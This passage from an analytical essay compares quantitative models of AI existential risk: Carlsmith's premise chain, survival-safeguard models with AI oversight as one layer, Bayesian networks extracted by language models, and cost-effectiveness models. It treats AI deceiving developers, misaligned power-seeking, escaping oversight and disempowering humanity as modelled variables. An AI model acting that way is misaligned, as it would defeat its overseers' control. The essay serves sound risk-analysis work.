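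Failing to condition properly is the hardest of these errors to avoid, and the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers show how large it can be. The nine reviewers who answered every question rank almost identically by the probabilities they gave to premise 3 and to premise 5. Suppose a reader trusts all nine equally and then learns that premises 1 to 4 have come true. The reader should now give more weight to reviewers who had expected this, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland, and almost none to Thorstad, who had thought it nearly impossible. A simple average gives sceptics full weight even on the later premises, where their answers should count least, and puts premise 5 at 53 percent. Weighting each reviewer by the probability they gave to the first four premises raises that average to 74 percent.

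Carlsmith accepted part of this. Soares had argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably go on to kill everyone, so few disasters would do that much damage and stop there. Carlsmith said he was thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect this connection. He wanted to make underlying causes, such as how competent institutions are or how suddenly AI improves, into premises.

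The same criticism applies in reverse to a long list of conditions for survival. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), posted under Soares's username, lists more than a dozen things that must go right. For example, at least one leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster, and time to carry it out. Alignment researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The team that first builds AGI must tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, and keep its technology from leaking. Soares put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent.

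Soares conceded that these conditions are correlated, because a civilisation that can meet one is more likely to meet the others. The probability of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate probabilities, and adding conditions can't push it below the chance that Soares is wrong about human competence. The remaining pessimism depends on that judgement, and the post's main evidence for it is the American government's response to COVID-19. Carlsmith had pointed instead to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl.

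One critic commenting on the post noted that the list also omits a premise, because it treats an early rogue AI's victory as nearly certain without saying so. Another noted that it leaves out the possibility of a huge effort to avert disaster after a warning. So a model can leave its most disputed probability unstated whether it assumes catastrophe or safety by default.

### Multiplying the failure of safeguards

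Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, also begin from survival, but they attach numbers to it. Their starting argument has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if one of four safeguards holds:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
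2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that do want to destroy humanity.

The philosophers picture these as slices of Swiss cheese, a standard image in accident prevention. Disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. The probability of destruction is

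P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fail) × P(4 fails | 1, 2 and 3 fail)

They worked this out for several imaginary people. The table gives the percent chance that each safeguard holds once the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
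| Moderate optimist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.25 |
| Alignment fan | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 21.6 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 47.9 |
| Pessimist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 65.6 |

None of these rows comes from a survey. Cappelen and colleagues use them to argue that a person would have to be unreasonably confident to put the risk below 5 percent. For example, someone who is 80 percent sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must still give alignment or oversight a 75 percent chance of working if it does, just to get the risk down to 5 percent. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each safeguard between 5 and 25 percent, and put the resulting risk between 24 and 81 percent. The lower figure should be 32 percent, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.

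The case for such low confidence depends heavily on the period being a few thousand years long. The argument against oversight is that small risks add up. A constant, independent risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to 63 percent over a thousand years. Time enters this model only through the reader's estimates, whereas in Bates's race it determines the winner.

The paper multiplies conditional probabilities as Carlsmith does but uses none of his premises, so his reviewers' answers can't be entered in its table. A footnote describes his calculation as similar in spirit "but with different premises". The paper also defines the outcome differently. It includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world in which AI rules politically and leaves people much freedom in private life. Carlsmith's premise 5 would probably be true of that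 world.

The paper does not reverse the argument as Soares did. Destruction still requires four safeguards to fail in a row, so any one of them is enough to save humanity. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 1 in 16, as Soares's rule predicts. The paper does reverse the burden of proof, since a sceptic has to name the safeguard that will hold and defend that claim.

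### Upper and lower bounds

In his commentary *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung treats the two kinds of chain as bounds on the risk. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound, as Carlsmith acknowledged. The product of the four failure probabilities is an upper bound, because AI can destroy humanity only if every safeguard fails, and humanity might survive even then. Dung suggests using both, since a lower bound above the upper one would show that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

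Using two chains' estimates to bracket a risk is sound when both chains are about the same event. Carlsmith's 5 percent and the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent are not bounds on a single probability, because Carlsmith's estimate covers disempowerment by 2070 and the optimist's covers a narrower set of outcomes over thousands of years.

Dung's example of a missing safeguard is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. That could happen without humans detecting or disabling anything. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they were happy to add this as a fifth survival story, and agreed that their model gives an upper bound on the risk. They doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They compared it to guessing whether a friend will skip a party, where you could miss a reason but illness,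 a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most of them. The comparison is generous to the model, because people know from experience why friends skip parties but have no experience of a civilisation surviving superintelligence.

### When safeguards affect one another

Adding stories is also difficult because the result depends on how many safeguards are counted. Suppose the moderate optimist adds "some other safeguard" and gives it a 50 percent chance of working. The risk falls from 6.25 to 3.125 percent. If "some other safeguard" actually covers four separate safeguards, each with a 50 percent chance of working, the risk falls to 0.39 percent. Grossi (2025) uses this case in *What are the odds?* to argue that there is no sensible basis for assigning a probability to possibilities nobody has thought of, so there is none for the total risk either, except under stated assumptions about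 those possibilities.

Marco Grossi's other criticism raises the risk estimate. The best tool for overseeing powerful AI may be other AI, but this kind of oversight fails if people have already failed to align AI. If half of the 50 percent chance that oversight works depended on aligned AI, that chance drops to 25 percent and the total risk rises from 6.25 to 9.375 percent. Grossi calls this a 33 percent increase, but it is 50 percent. A ban on powerful AI is also a crude form of oversight, and it too has failed by this point in the argument. If the 50 percent is divided equally among three kinds of oversight and only one remains, the total risk is 10.4 percent.

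These figures depend on giving every category equal probability, and dividing alignment or bans into kinds would change them. As Grossi says, the formula is unaffected. Cappelen and colleagues asked for the chance that oversight works *given* that alignment has failed, so a careful respondent would have excluded aligned overseers from the start. Grossi's example shows how easily a person who answers "50 percent, I have no idea" forgets that condition.

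The more serious problem is that trying one safeguard can weaken another. Grossi imagines an accident that leads to a partial ban. Funding for AI research dries up, but a powerful system appears anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the tools for controlling it are out of date. The system might also conclude from the record that humanity tried to prevent its existence. Grossi cites nuclear power as a precedent, where backlash after accidents may have delayed safer reactors.

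Cappelen and colleagues describe an interaction in the opposite direction, where the success of one safeguard prevents another from being adopted. In their scenario, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend research on how to turn accidents into bans, but they do not recommend causing accidents.

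Suppose that the first safeguard has a 50 percent chance of holding, and that alignment and oversight each have the same chance if nobody attempts a ban. The risk without an attempt is 12.5 percent. Suppose also that a failed attempt raises the chance that alignment fails to 60 percent and the chance that oversight fails to 70 percent. If the ban has a 50 percent chance of working, attempting it lowers the risk only to 10.5 percent, instead of the 6.25 percent in the table. If the ban has a 20 percent chance of working, attempting it raises the risk to 16.8 percent. This effect can't be seen in a single chain of probabilities, which averages over whether anybody attempts a ban. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the risk given a particular strategy may be the more useful figure for choosing a strategy.

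## Bayesian networks and probabilistic programs

Unlike a single chain of premises, a Bayesian network can treat worlds with and without an attempted ban separately. It is a graph of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. To find the probability of a complete set of outcomes, we take one entry from each table and multiply:

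P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

Carlsmith's calculation is a special case of a Bayesian network. If each of his six premises could depend on all the earlier ones, the full network would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 probabilities. Carlsmith estimates only the six that assume every earlier premise is true. The other 57 apply when an earlier premise is false, and his product leaves out any risk from those cases, so it is a lower bound on the total risk. A network can include that risk, but only if someone estimates the missing probabilities.

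### One step with two causes

Meyer's master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), used language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. The table below, from the network for Carlsmith's report, gives the chance that developers deploy a potentially misaligned system, which is roughly the first half of premise 4.

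| Incentives to build APS systems | Does the AI deceive its developers? | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

The overall chance of deployment depends on the probabilities of its two causes, strong incentives and deception. If incentives are strong with Carlsmith's 80 percent probability, and deception has an independent probability of 22 percent, the chance of deployment is 70 percent, which matches the language model's overall figure. About a tenth of these deployments happen when incentives are weak, a possibility that Carlsmith's chain leaves out.

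The network also lets us reason from effects back to causes. If we learn that developers have deployed such a system, the probability of strong incentives rises from 80 to 90 percent and the probability of deception from 22 to 26 percent. If we learn instead that they have held it back, the probabilities fall to 58 and 12 percent.

Forcing an outcome is different from observing it. If a law forbids deployment, we learn nothing about incentives from seeing that nobody deploys, so the probability that those incentives exist should stay at 80 percent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the rules for such cases. The modeller deletes the arrows leading into the deployment variable, sets it to "withhold", and recalculates everything that depends on it. Someone who treated the forced lack of deployment as an ordinary observation would wrongly conclude that the law had reduced the commercial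 pressure.

One variable can also affect several later steps. A system that can deceive its developers may be harder to stop afterwards, so deception could have one arrow to deployment and another to disempowerment. Like the difficulty of alignment, this shared cause can raise the total risk without changing the average probability of any step.

Some forecasters have put numbers on this kind of updating. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the background chapter of Meyer's thesis, reproduces results from a 2024 study by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 17 percent. They gave a 54 percent chance to a power-seeking warning shot by 2050. They put the chance of extinction at 23.4 percent if the warning shot happens and 10.5 percent if it doesn't. The weighted average is 17.5 percent, close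 to their overall estimate, as it should be if their forecasts are consistent. They apparently saw a warning shot more as evidence that AI is dangerous than as a chance for society to respond, although Carlsmith had cited such warnings as a reason for some optimism about premise 4.

### From text to network

Meyer named the software AMTAIR ("Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling") after the hand-built *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*. Meyer estimated that formalising one argument with that project's methods took 200 to 400 hours of expert time, including interviews and revisions.

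The first attempt to automate the work failed. The language model produced a plausible network, but half the variables were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and the probabilities had no clear connection to the text. Another run gave a different structure altogether. Meyer responded by separating two questions, what causes what and how likely each thing is. *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter on the software, describes the process:

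1. A program converts a paper or blog post to plain text and picks out the parts that contain arguments.
2. A language model (Meyer used GPT-4 and Claude) lists the variables and their causes in an indented outline, with each cause below its effect. The notation adapts ArgDown, an existing format for mapping arguments. A person can correct the outline before any numbers go in.
3. A program reads the outline and writes a question for every probability the network needs. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities.
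4. The language model answers the questions. It uses the author's numbers where there are any and otherwise translates words into numbers, so that "very likely" might become 85 percent.
5. A program builds the network and draws it as an interactive diagram.

If a probability is missing, the software assumes as little as possible, which means 50 percent for a yes-or-no variable when nothing else is known. Meyer calls this conservative, but that depends on the variable. Fifty percent is far too high for a rare event, while multiplying six 50 percent guesses gives a risk of only 1.6 percent, as in Soares's criticism of long chains.

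Step 2 can leave out relevant variables, as it does with alignment in one of Meyer's own examples. The source passage describes AI improving itself rapidly and then seeking power, which threatens humanity "without solved alignment". The outline includes only AGI, an intelligence explosion, power-seeking and existential risk, in that order, so nobody could use the resulting network to estimate how much solving alignment would help.

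### What it made of Carlsmith's report

The network for Carlsmith's report has 23 variables and 29 arrows, and its longest path from cause to catastrophe has six levels. A table of every combination of 23 yes-or-no variables would have about 8.4 million rows, but the software needed only a little over 100 questions because each variable depends directly on few others.

The network splits Carlsmith's premises into smaller claims. Premise 4 becomes variables for deception, deployment decisions and misaligned power-seeking, and premise 5 becomes variables for the scale of the power-seeking and human disempowerment. Technical factors affect how difficult alignment is, and attempts at correction can interrupt the path to catastrophe. Misaligned power-seeking is the most central variable, with several causes and several effects. The network is more detailed than the six premises, but Carlsmith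 gave only six probabilities, so the language model had to infer most of the others from his prose.

The network gives 5 percent as the probability of existential catastrophe, the same as Carlsmith's total. But its other numbers don't support that figure. It puts human disempowerment at 20.8 percent, the chance of catastrophe given disempowerment at 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe without it at zero. Together these imply

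0.208 × 0.95 + 0.792 × 0 ≈ 0.198

or about 20 percent, four times the stated risk. Carlsmith's own figure for disempowerment is 5.4 percent. The 20.8 percent equals 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40, the product of his first three premises, so the language model may have stopped multiplying too early.

The contradiction was possible because AMTAIR collects more numbers than a Bayesian network needs. Only variables without causes need an unconditional probability, since those probabilities and the conditional probability tables determine the rest. AMTAIR prompts the language model for an unconditional probability for every variable, and the published drawing code labels the boxes with those answers. The 5 percent in the diagram therefore came from the language model, which probably copied Carlsmith's total, and not from a calculation through the network.

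A similar error appears in Meyer's first test, a standard textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. It rains 20 percent of the time, and the sprinkler runs 1 percent of the time when it rains and 40 percent when it doesn't. The sprinkler therefore runs 32.2 percent of the time, and the grass is wet about 45 percent of the time. The published results swap these figures, listing 32.2 percent for wet grass and 44.8 percent for the sprinkler. Meyer correctly reports that all the probabilities add up to one, but that check can't detect probabilities assigned to the wrong variable.

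The discrepancy matters for the thesis's policy example. Meyer supposes that requiring companies to certify a system as safe before deploying it would cut the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 70 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, lowering the risk of catastrophe from 5 to about 1.2 percent. If the risk is proportional to the chance of deployment, a network that starts at 20 percent risk would still be at 3 to 6 percent after the rule, about where Meyer's example starts. Meyer presents the policy-testing tools as part of an ideal version, so the 1.2 percent is best read as an illustration.

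### Checking the extraction

The check on the Carlsmith network compared it with two new outlines, although Meyer describes it as validation against the MTAIR original. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who had experience in formal logic and argument analysis, independently turned Carlsmith's report into networks by hand. They did the same for a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. The software found the same main route from capabilities through deployment to catastrophe, and its probabilities fell within the range of the human readings. However, each probability can fall within that range while the network as a whole is inconsistent.

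The two human readers also disagreed with each other. According to *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, they overlapped on roughly 85 percent of the main causal links and 70 percent of the variables, but the correlation between their probabilities was only about 0.6. For the Bucknall paper, their estimates of one conditional probability differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Much of this disagreement comes from the text, since a statement that AI "may intensify" cyber warfare doesn't specify a probability.

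The same appendix gives accuracy figures for the software:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Structure of well-organised arguments (F1 score) | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Drop in performance on informal blog posts | about 20% |
| Probabilities within 15 points of expert estimates | 70% of cases |

An F1 score combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the software found. A perfect score is 1. These results are rough. The appendix doesn't give the number of documents behind them, and the main chapter leaves full validation to future work and discusses what it "would likely reveal".

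Errors of 15 points matter a great deal when probabilities are multiplied. Lowering all six of Carlsmith's probabilities by 15 points gives a total of 0.8 percent, and raising them all by 15 points, with premise 6 capped at 100 percent, gives 18 percent. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but by the appendix's own figures, about three estimates in ten are off by more than 15 points.

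The software had trouble with unstated assumptions, nested conditions, words whose meaning varies, such as "significant", and phrases such as "this approach" that refer to something several paragraphs earlier. Even with the language model at its least random setting, different runs could give different networks. Meyer proposed testing the software with contradictory and deliberately misleading texts but did not do so. The far stronger language models available by late 2026 would probably make fewer reading errors, but they still couldn't recover a probability that the author never had in mind.

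### Writing the chain as a program

A Bayesian network with fixed probability tables gives one probability of catastrophe. A probabilistic program can also represent uncertainty about the probabilities in those tables, because its variables can be distributions. Guesstimate does this in a spreadsheet, where a cell can hold a range instead of a number. Squiggle is a small programming language for the same purpose. In both, the user writes ordinary arithmetic, and the software combines the distributions, usually by Monte Carlo sampling.

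The program below is an illustration in Squiggle, not a published model. It encodes the six premises with Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities as the means.

```
// Illustration only: Carlsmith's six premises with a spread around each
premise(p) = beta(10 * p, 10 * (1 - p))
feasible       = premise(0.65)
incentives     = premise(0.80)
alignmentHard  = premise(0.40)
majorDamage    = premise(0.65)
disempowerment = premise(0.40)
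catastrophe    = premise(0.95)
risk = feasible * incentives * alignmentHard * majorDamage * disempowerment * catastrophe
{mean: mean(risk), median: quantile(risk, 0.5), high: quantile(risk, 0.95)}
```

A beta distribution suits a probability because it covers values between 0 and 1. The concentration parameter is 10, and a larger value would make the distributions narrower. For a premise with a mean of 40 percent, the 90 percent range is about 17 to 66 percent. The program's mean risk is 5.1 percent, the same as the product of Carlsmith's six premise probabilities. The median is about 4.3 percent, and 90 percent of the distribution lies between about 1 and 12 percent.

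Each call to *premise* draws a value independently, so the program leaves out shared causes, as Bates's model did, unless the programmer adds a draw for them. Squiggle and Guesstimate carry uncertainty from inputs to outputs, but they are less suited to reasoning backwards from evidence because they have no general way to enter an observed disaster and revise all the earlier variables. Bayesian networks do this easily, as do fuller probabilistic programming languages such as Stan and PyMC.

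Few published versions of the premise chain treat the inputs as distributions. The main ones are Carlsmith's own rough simulation in 2021, Bates's sampling of survey answers in 2022, and the Analytica model in 2023. A Squiggle version would be short enough for a reader to check line by line, which is hard to do with a model of 150 objects, but it would add no new information to these three.

*News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) presents models that draw on news, in response to a shortage of practical and accessible tools for assessing AI risks. News could help with the early part of Carlsmith's chain, for example by showing how often developers deploy systems that misbehave. Premises 5 and 6 would still rest on judgement, because there are no reports of humanity's permanent disempowerment to count.

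### What automation can check

The clearest gain is speed. AMTAIR took less than two minutes on the Bucknall paper, while the two human readers needed four to six hours each. This is a fairer comparison than the 200 to 400 hours for an MTAIR model, which included much more work than reading a text. At two minutes a paper, a researcher could extract networks from dozens of authors and look for the variables on which they disagree. The outlines are useful for this even without probabilities. A failed extraction can also be informative, because the software sometimes fails at an ambiguity in the text that human readers hadn't noticed.

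Software could also catch some of AMTAIR's errors. A program can calculate every unconditional probability from the tables and flag any that differs from the extracted figure, which would have exposed both the 20 percent risk and the swapped sprinkler numbers. The thesis's background chapter lists premises that differ from Carlsmith's, which a comparison with his report would have caught. A language model could make that comparison, but only if given the right version of the report.

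Connecting the network to outside evidence is harder. Meyer wanted live forecasts from platforms such as Metaculus to update the probabilities, but those forecasts concern dated events, and a question about AGI by 2030 doesn't match a variable for APS systems. The software would need to estimate how much the two definitions overlap, and a small mismatch at premise 1 would affect every later step.

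Comparing an extracted network with its source text cannot show that the author chose the right steps. Lifland argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's framing, which centres on avoiding catastrophe, may bias Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards low estimates. AMTAIR instructs the language model to recover the author's own causal model and not to impose another one. If Lifland is right, a perfect extraction would reproduce the bias, and repeating the extraction would not remove it. Extracting Soares's argument as well would provide a rival structure to compare with Carlsmith's, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight each one deserves.

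## Cost-effectiveness models that compare AI risk with other causes

Deciding which structure to trust would still leave a funder unable to choose between projects. Money spent on a 5 percent risk that nobody can reduce does less good than money spent halving a 0.1 percent risk. A funder also needs to know how far a project would lower the risk, what it would cost, and how much the averted loss is worth:

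value per dollar = (Δ × L) / C

Here Δ is the expected fall in the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the project. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on research at the think tank Rethink Priorities, breaks Δ down further, because a project can fail or backfire. In symbols:

Δ = e × [g × d − (1 − g) × h]

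The chance that the project has any effect is e, and the chance that the effect is good is g. A good effect lowers the risk by d, and a bad one raises it by h.

Carlsmith's estimate can enter the calculation through d, the amount by which a project reduces the risk. If the project removes a fraction f of an existing risk r, then d = f × r, so for a given f, doubling the risk doubles the project's value. A modeller can instead estimate d directly, in percentage points. The size of the risk then matters only as an upper limit on d.

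In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy described twelve hypothetical projects by how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk they remove per $1 billion, and counted only the people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years. The fourth project removes 1.6 basis points on average. Duffy's simulation put it at 188 years of life per $1,000, compared with 19.1 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the project. Eight billion people living for 150 years make 1.2 trillion years of life, and 0.00016 of that is 192 million years per $1 billion, or 192 years per $1,000.

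### How the 2023 model works

Rethink Priorities' main tool for comparing AI risk with other causes is its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a web program released in November 2023. It covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and reports results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life.

The program uses Monte Carlo sampling, with 150,000 runs by default. In each run it draws a value for every input from a distribution that the user can change. It then randomly determines whether the project has an effect, whether the effect is good, and whether a catastrophe happens. In most runs the project makes no difference, because no catastrophe was coming or because one happens anyway. In a few runs the project saves humanity, and the program adds up the years of life that follow, stopping by default at the year 3023.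 In a few others the project causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

The designers simulated successes and failures separately so that donors could see how often their money would achieve nothing. Multiplying each project's value by its chance of success would have given the same average without showing this.

To set the baseline risk, the user divides the future into "risk eras" and gives each a fixed yearly probability of extinction. In its description of the model, Rethink Priorities gives no default probability for AI misalignment and says only that the team assumed a fairly low yearly risk even where the risk per century is high.

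The model includes none of Carlsmith's six premises. To enter his estimate of 5 percent by 2070, a user would have to spread it over 49 years, which gives about 0.1 percent a year. If the era lasted a century, that rate would add up to 9.9 percent, nearly twice his estimate. A constant rate also ignores his view that there is little danger until somebody builds APS systems.

A model that replaces the six premises with one risk estimate doesn't show which premise a project affects. Using Carlsmith's probabilities, a project that lowers premise 3 from 40 to 35 percent cuts the total risk by 0.64 percentage points, while one that lowers premise 1 from 65 to 60 percent cuts it by 0.40 points. The model's users have to work out such effects themselves and enter the result. But they can use any risk estimate, including one from somebody like Soares who rejects the six steps, and they can compare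 AI with pandemics, which Carlsmith's premises don't cover.

The two also count different outcomes. Carlsmith's total includes worlds in which people survive but have permanently lost control. The 2023 model counts extinction and smaller catastrophes, and Rethink Priorities confirmed to a forum reader that the model leaves out outcomes as bad as extinction that people survive. Entering Carlsmith's figure in the model would therefore treat every AI takeover as human extinction.

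### A calculation with the default inputs

The model came with template projects. The largest AI project, the "AI Misalignment Megaproject", costs between $8 billion and $28 billion and has a 97.3 percent chance of no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70 percent chance that it lowers the risk and a 30 percent chance that it raises it. A bad effect is 30 percent as large as a good one.

The remaining input is the size of a good effect. A forum reader quoted a default from the model under which success "reduces absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.001 and 0.05". This is presumably the megaproject's range, since the template for a small AI project had a range of 0.000001 to 0.000055. Suppose that success lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is inside the range. Then

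Δ = 0.027 × (0.70 × 0.01 − 0.30 × 0.003) ≈ 0.00016

This reduction is 1.6 basis points, the same as Duffy's fourth project achieves for $1 billion. Ten billion people living for a thousand years make 10 trillion years of life, so the project saves about 1.6 billion years on average. At a cost of $18 billion, that is about 92 years per $1,000. A user who ran the full model with its defaults got 154. The two figures are close, given that the hand calculation leaves out smaller catastrophes and any later extinction.

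The calculation depends on reading "absolute" literally, but elsewhere the team wrote that it measures a project by the *proportional* reduction in yearly risk. If the 1 percent is a proportion of Carlsmith's 5 percent risk, the result falls from 92 to under 5, and the megaproject does less good per dollar than bed nets. The model's output fits the absolute reading better, in which case the baseline risk has little influence on the project's value over the next thousand years. The wording also confused users. One calculated that the template lowers existential risk by about 0.6 percent. At a 3 percent chance of success, a successful project would have to remove 20 percentage points to achieve that, four times the top of the range.

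With the same inputs, the project prevents extinction in about 28 of 150,000 runs and causes it in about four. When users allowed for a long future, the average swung between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next, because a single backfire in a run where humanity would have colonised space quickly could outweigh all the other results. The team found that the average became stable only after billions of runs. A reader suggested simulating the value of survival separately and multiplying it by the chance that the project makes a difference, which would avoid having nearly every run return zero.

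### How AI projects ranked

The table shows one user's results with the defaults, in DALYs averted per $1,000. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores across the model's settings for risk aversion.

| Project | Average | Range across attitudes to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken welfare campaigns | 719 | 221 to 717 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | −56 to 154 |
| Portfolio of projects on biological risk | 132 | 0 to 132 |
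| Nanotechnology safety megaproject | 73 | −10 to 73 |
| A good global health project | 39 | 31 to 39 |
| Minimum standard of the charity evaluator GiveWell | 21 | 16 to 21 |
| Cash transfers to poor households | 1.7 | 1 to 2 |

The megaproject beats the global health projects on average but can be worse than doing nothing for a cautious donor. Chicken campaigns lead under every setting, but that result depends on how much weight a chicken's suffering gets relative to a person's. In the report on the next few generations, when Duffy replaced Rethink Priorities' own estimates of this weight with much lower ones, the value of chicken campaigns fell from 1,132 to 73, below that of ten of the twelve existential risk projects.

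Rethink Priorities told readers to put very little trust in the default inputs for individual projects. The team had meant to supply authoritative figures but could not agree on them. One reader thought a project to prevent natural disasters should not score about as well as the AI projects, because natural disasters rarely threaten human extinction. The team answered that most of the project's value over a thousand years came from preventing smaller disasters, which kill many people without causing extinction.

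Others found the AI defaults too pessimistic, and one thought $8 billion should buy more than a 3 percent chance of success. The team replied that money helps only if alignment is neither too hard to solve nor so easy that somebody would solve it anyway, and that developers would still have to adopt the solution. This is a reasonable argument for a low number, but it doesn't show why the number should be 3 percent rather than 10. According to Clatterbuck, researchers typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion. The worked example above comes to 0.09, just below that range, so a user who accepted the researchers' estimates could raise the megaproject's value by a factor of up to about a hundred.

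### Three kinds of risk aversion

"Risk-averse" can describe donors who want quite different things. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, also by Duffy, separates three attitudes:

- Some donors give extra weight to preventing the worst states of the world. This usually favours work on existential risk.
- Some dislike the thought that their own money might achieve nothing or do harm. This counts against projects that nearly always fail, however large the stakes.
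- Some distrust bets whose probabilities nobody knows. Most work on AI risk is a bet of this kind.

Duffy compared a speculative existential risk project with a safer one that has a smaller expected benefit. A little of the second attitude toward risk made the speculative project worse than doing nothing, while the safer one was still better than doing nothing. A donor who cares only about the expected number of lives saved would give up saving 10 people for certain to take any chance above 1 percent of saving 1,000. In Duffy's model, a donor who requires at least a 3 percent chance in this choice would fund none of the existential risk projects.

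The first attitude gives less support to AI work than it seems to. Clatterbuck pointed out that a donor who fears the worst outcome should be especially wary of a project that might cause it, and that this outcome may be a long, miserable future under an AI dictatorship rather than extinction.

### When the baseline risk cancels out

The results depend even more on how long humanity would last after surviving AI than on attitudes to risk. In Duffy's comparison, existential risk projects were about as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns for hens if their benefits lasted 100 to 1,000 years. If the benefits lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years, the projects were five to a hundred times better than the best alternatives.

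Clatterbuck also reported a less intuitive point, from the philosophers Toby Ord and David Thorstad, that a high background risk makes preventing any one catastrophe *less* valuable, because another will probably follow. A simple case shows how. Suppose that humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century, that each century survived is worth v, and that a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk. Surviving the century is worth v/r on average, counting the centuries that may follow. The project's value is

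f × r × (v / r) = f × v

The size of the risk cancels out, so Carlsmith's estimate of it doesn't affect the result. Removing 1 percent of the risk is worth a hundredth of a century of human life whether the risk is 5 percent or 50 percent.

Many people who work on AI risk believe instead that we live in a "time of perils", in which the danger is high now but will fall sharply if we survive. If the risk per century after this one is q, the value becomes f × r × v/q. With r at 5 percent and q at 0.1 percent, removing 1 percent of the risk is worth half a century of human life, fifty times as much as before. Under this assumption, doubling r doubles the value. So the effect of Carlsmith's 5 percent on a project's value depends on what the donor assumes about risk in later centuries.

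Assumptions about growth widen the gap further. Clatterbuck's colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán combined several scenarios for how risk changes over time with several for how the value of each period changes. In his model, the future is worth 110 million times as much if a time of perils is followed by expansion into space as it is under constant risk with no growth.

The default cutoff at the year 3023 was the team's compromise between such views, and readers criticised it as too early. One valued survival at the equivalent of 10^70 happy human lives and feared that the model undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10^20. The team agreed that the model underestimates the far future, but pointed out that users can extend the cutoff and raise the speed of expansion and the population around each star. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*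 defends the cutoff, arguing that the measurable effects of projects such as health programmes fade within decades and that we have little reason to expect to influence worlds far from our own. Neither side can test its claim. Another reader pointed out that the model counts long-run effects for existential risk projects but not for health or animal projects, so the cutoff also affects how fairly it compares causes. The team accepted this and said it had counted only the benefits people usually claim for each cause, because side effects would add more noise than information.

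### The 2026 successor

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a cross-cause model, which it uses to divide a pooled donation fund. The model starts with a total extinction risk and splits it between AI, biological and nuclear causes, still without deriving AI's share from a chain of premises. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* calls the split "genuinely uncertain" and warns that small changes in it can move significant portions of the allocation.

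The new model handles disagreement about values more openly. It contains 14 "worldviews", each with its own weights for animals, future periods and risk, and combines their recommendations. Five worldviews, with 30 percent of the total credence, ignore everything more than a century away, so the far future can't determine the whole result. For the rest, the modellers largely adopted the time of perils assumption, partly because it is common among people who work on these risks and partly because it makes the mathematics manageable. They listed adding other risk paths as a future improvement.

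Two of the model's rules for cautious donors, described in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, would have greatly reduced the estimated value of the 2023 megaproject. One multiplies harmful outcomes by five. In the worked example, this replaces 0.70 − 0.09 with 0.70 − 0.45, which removes about 60 percent of the project's value. The other gradually discounts the best 2.5 percent of outcomes and ignores the best 0.1 percent. The megaproject prevents extinction in only about 0.02 percent of runs, so this rule would ignore all of those runs while still counting the ones in which the project backfires.

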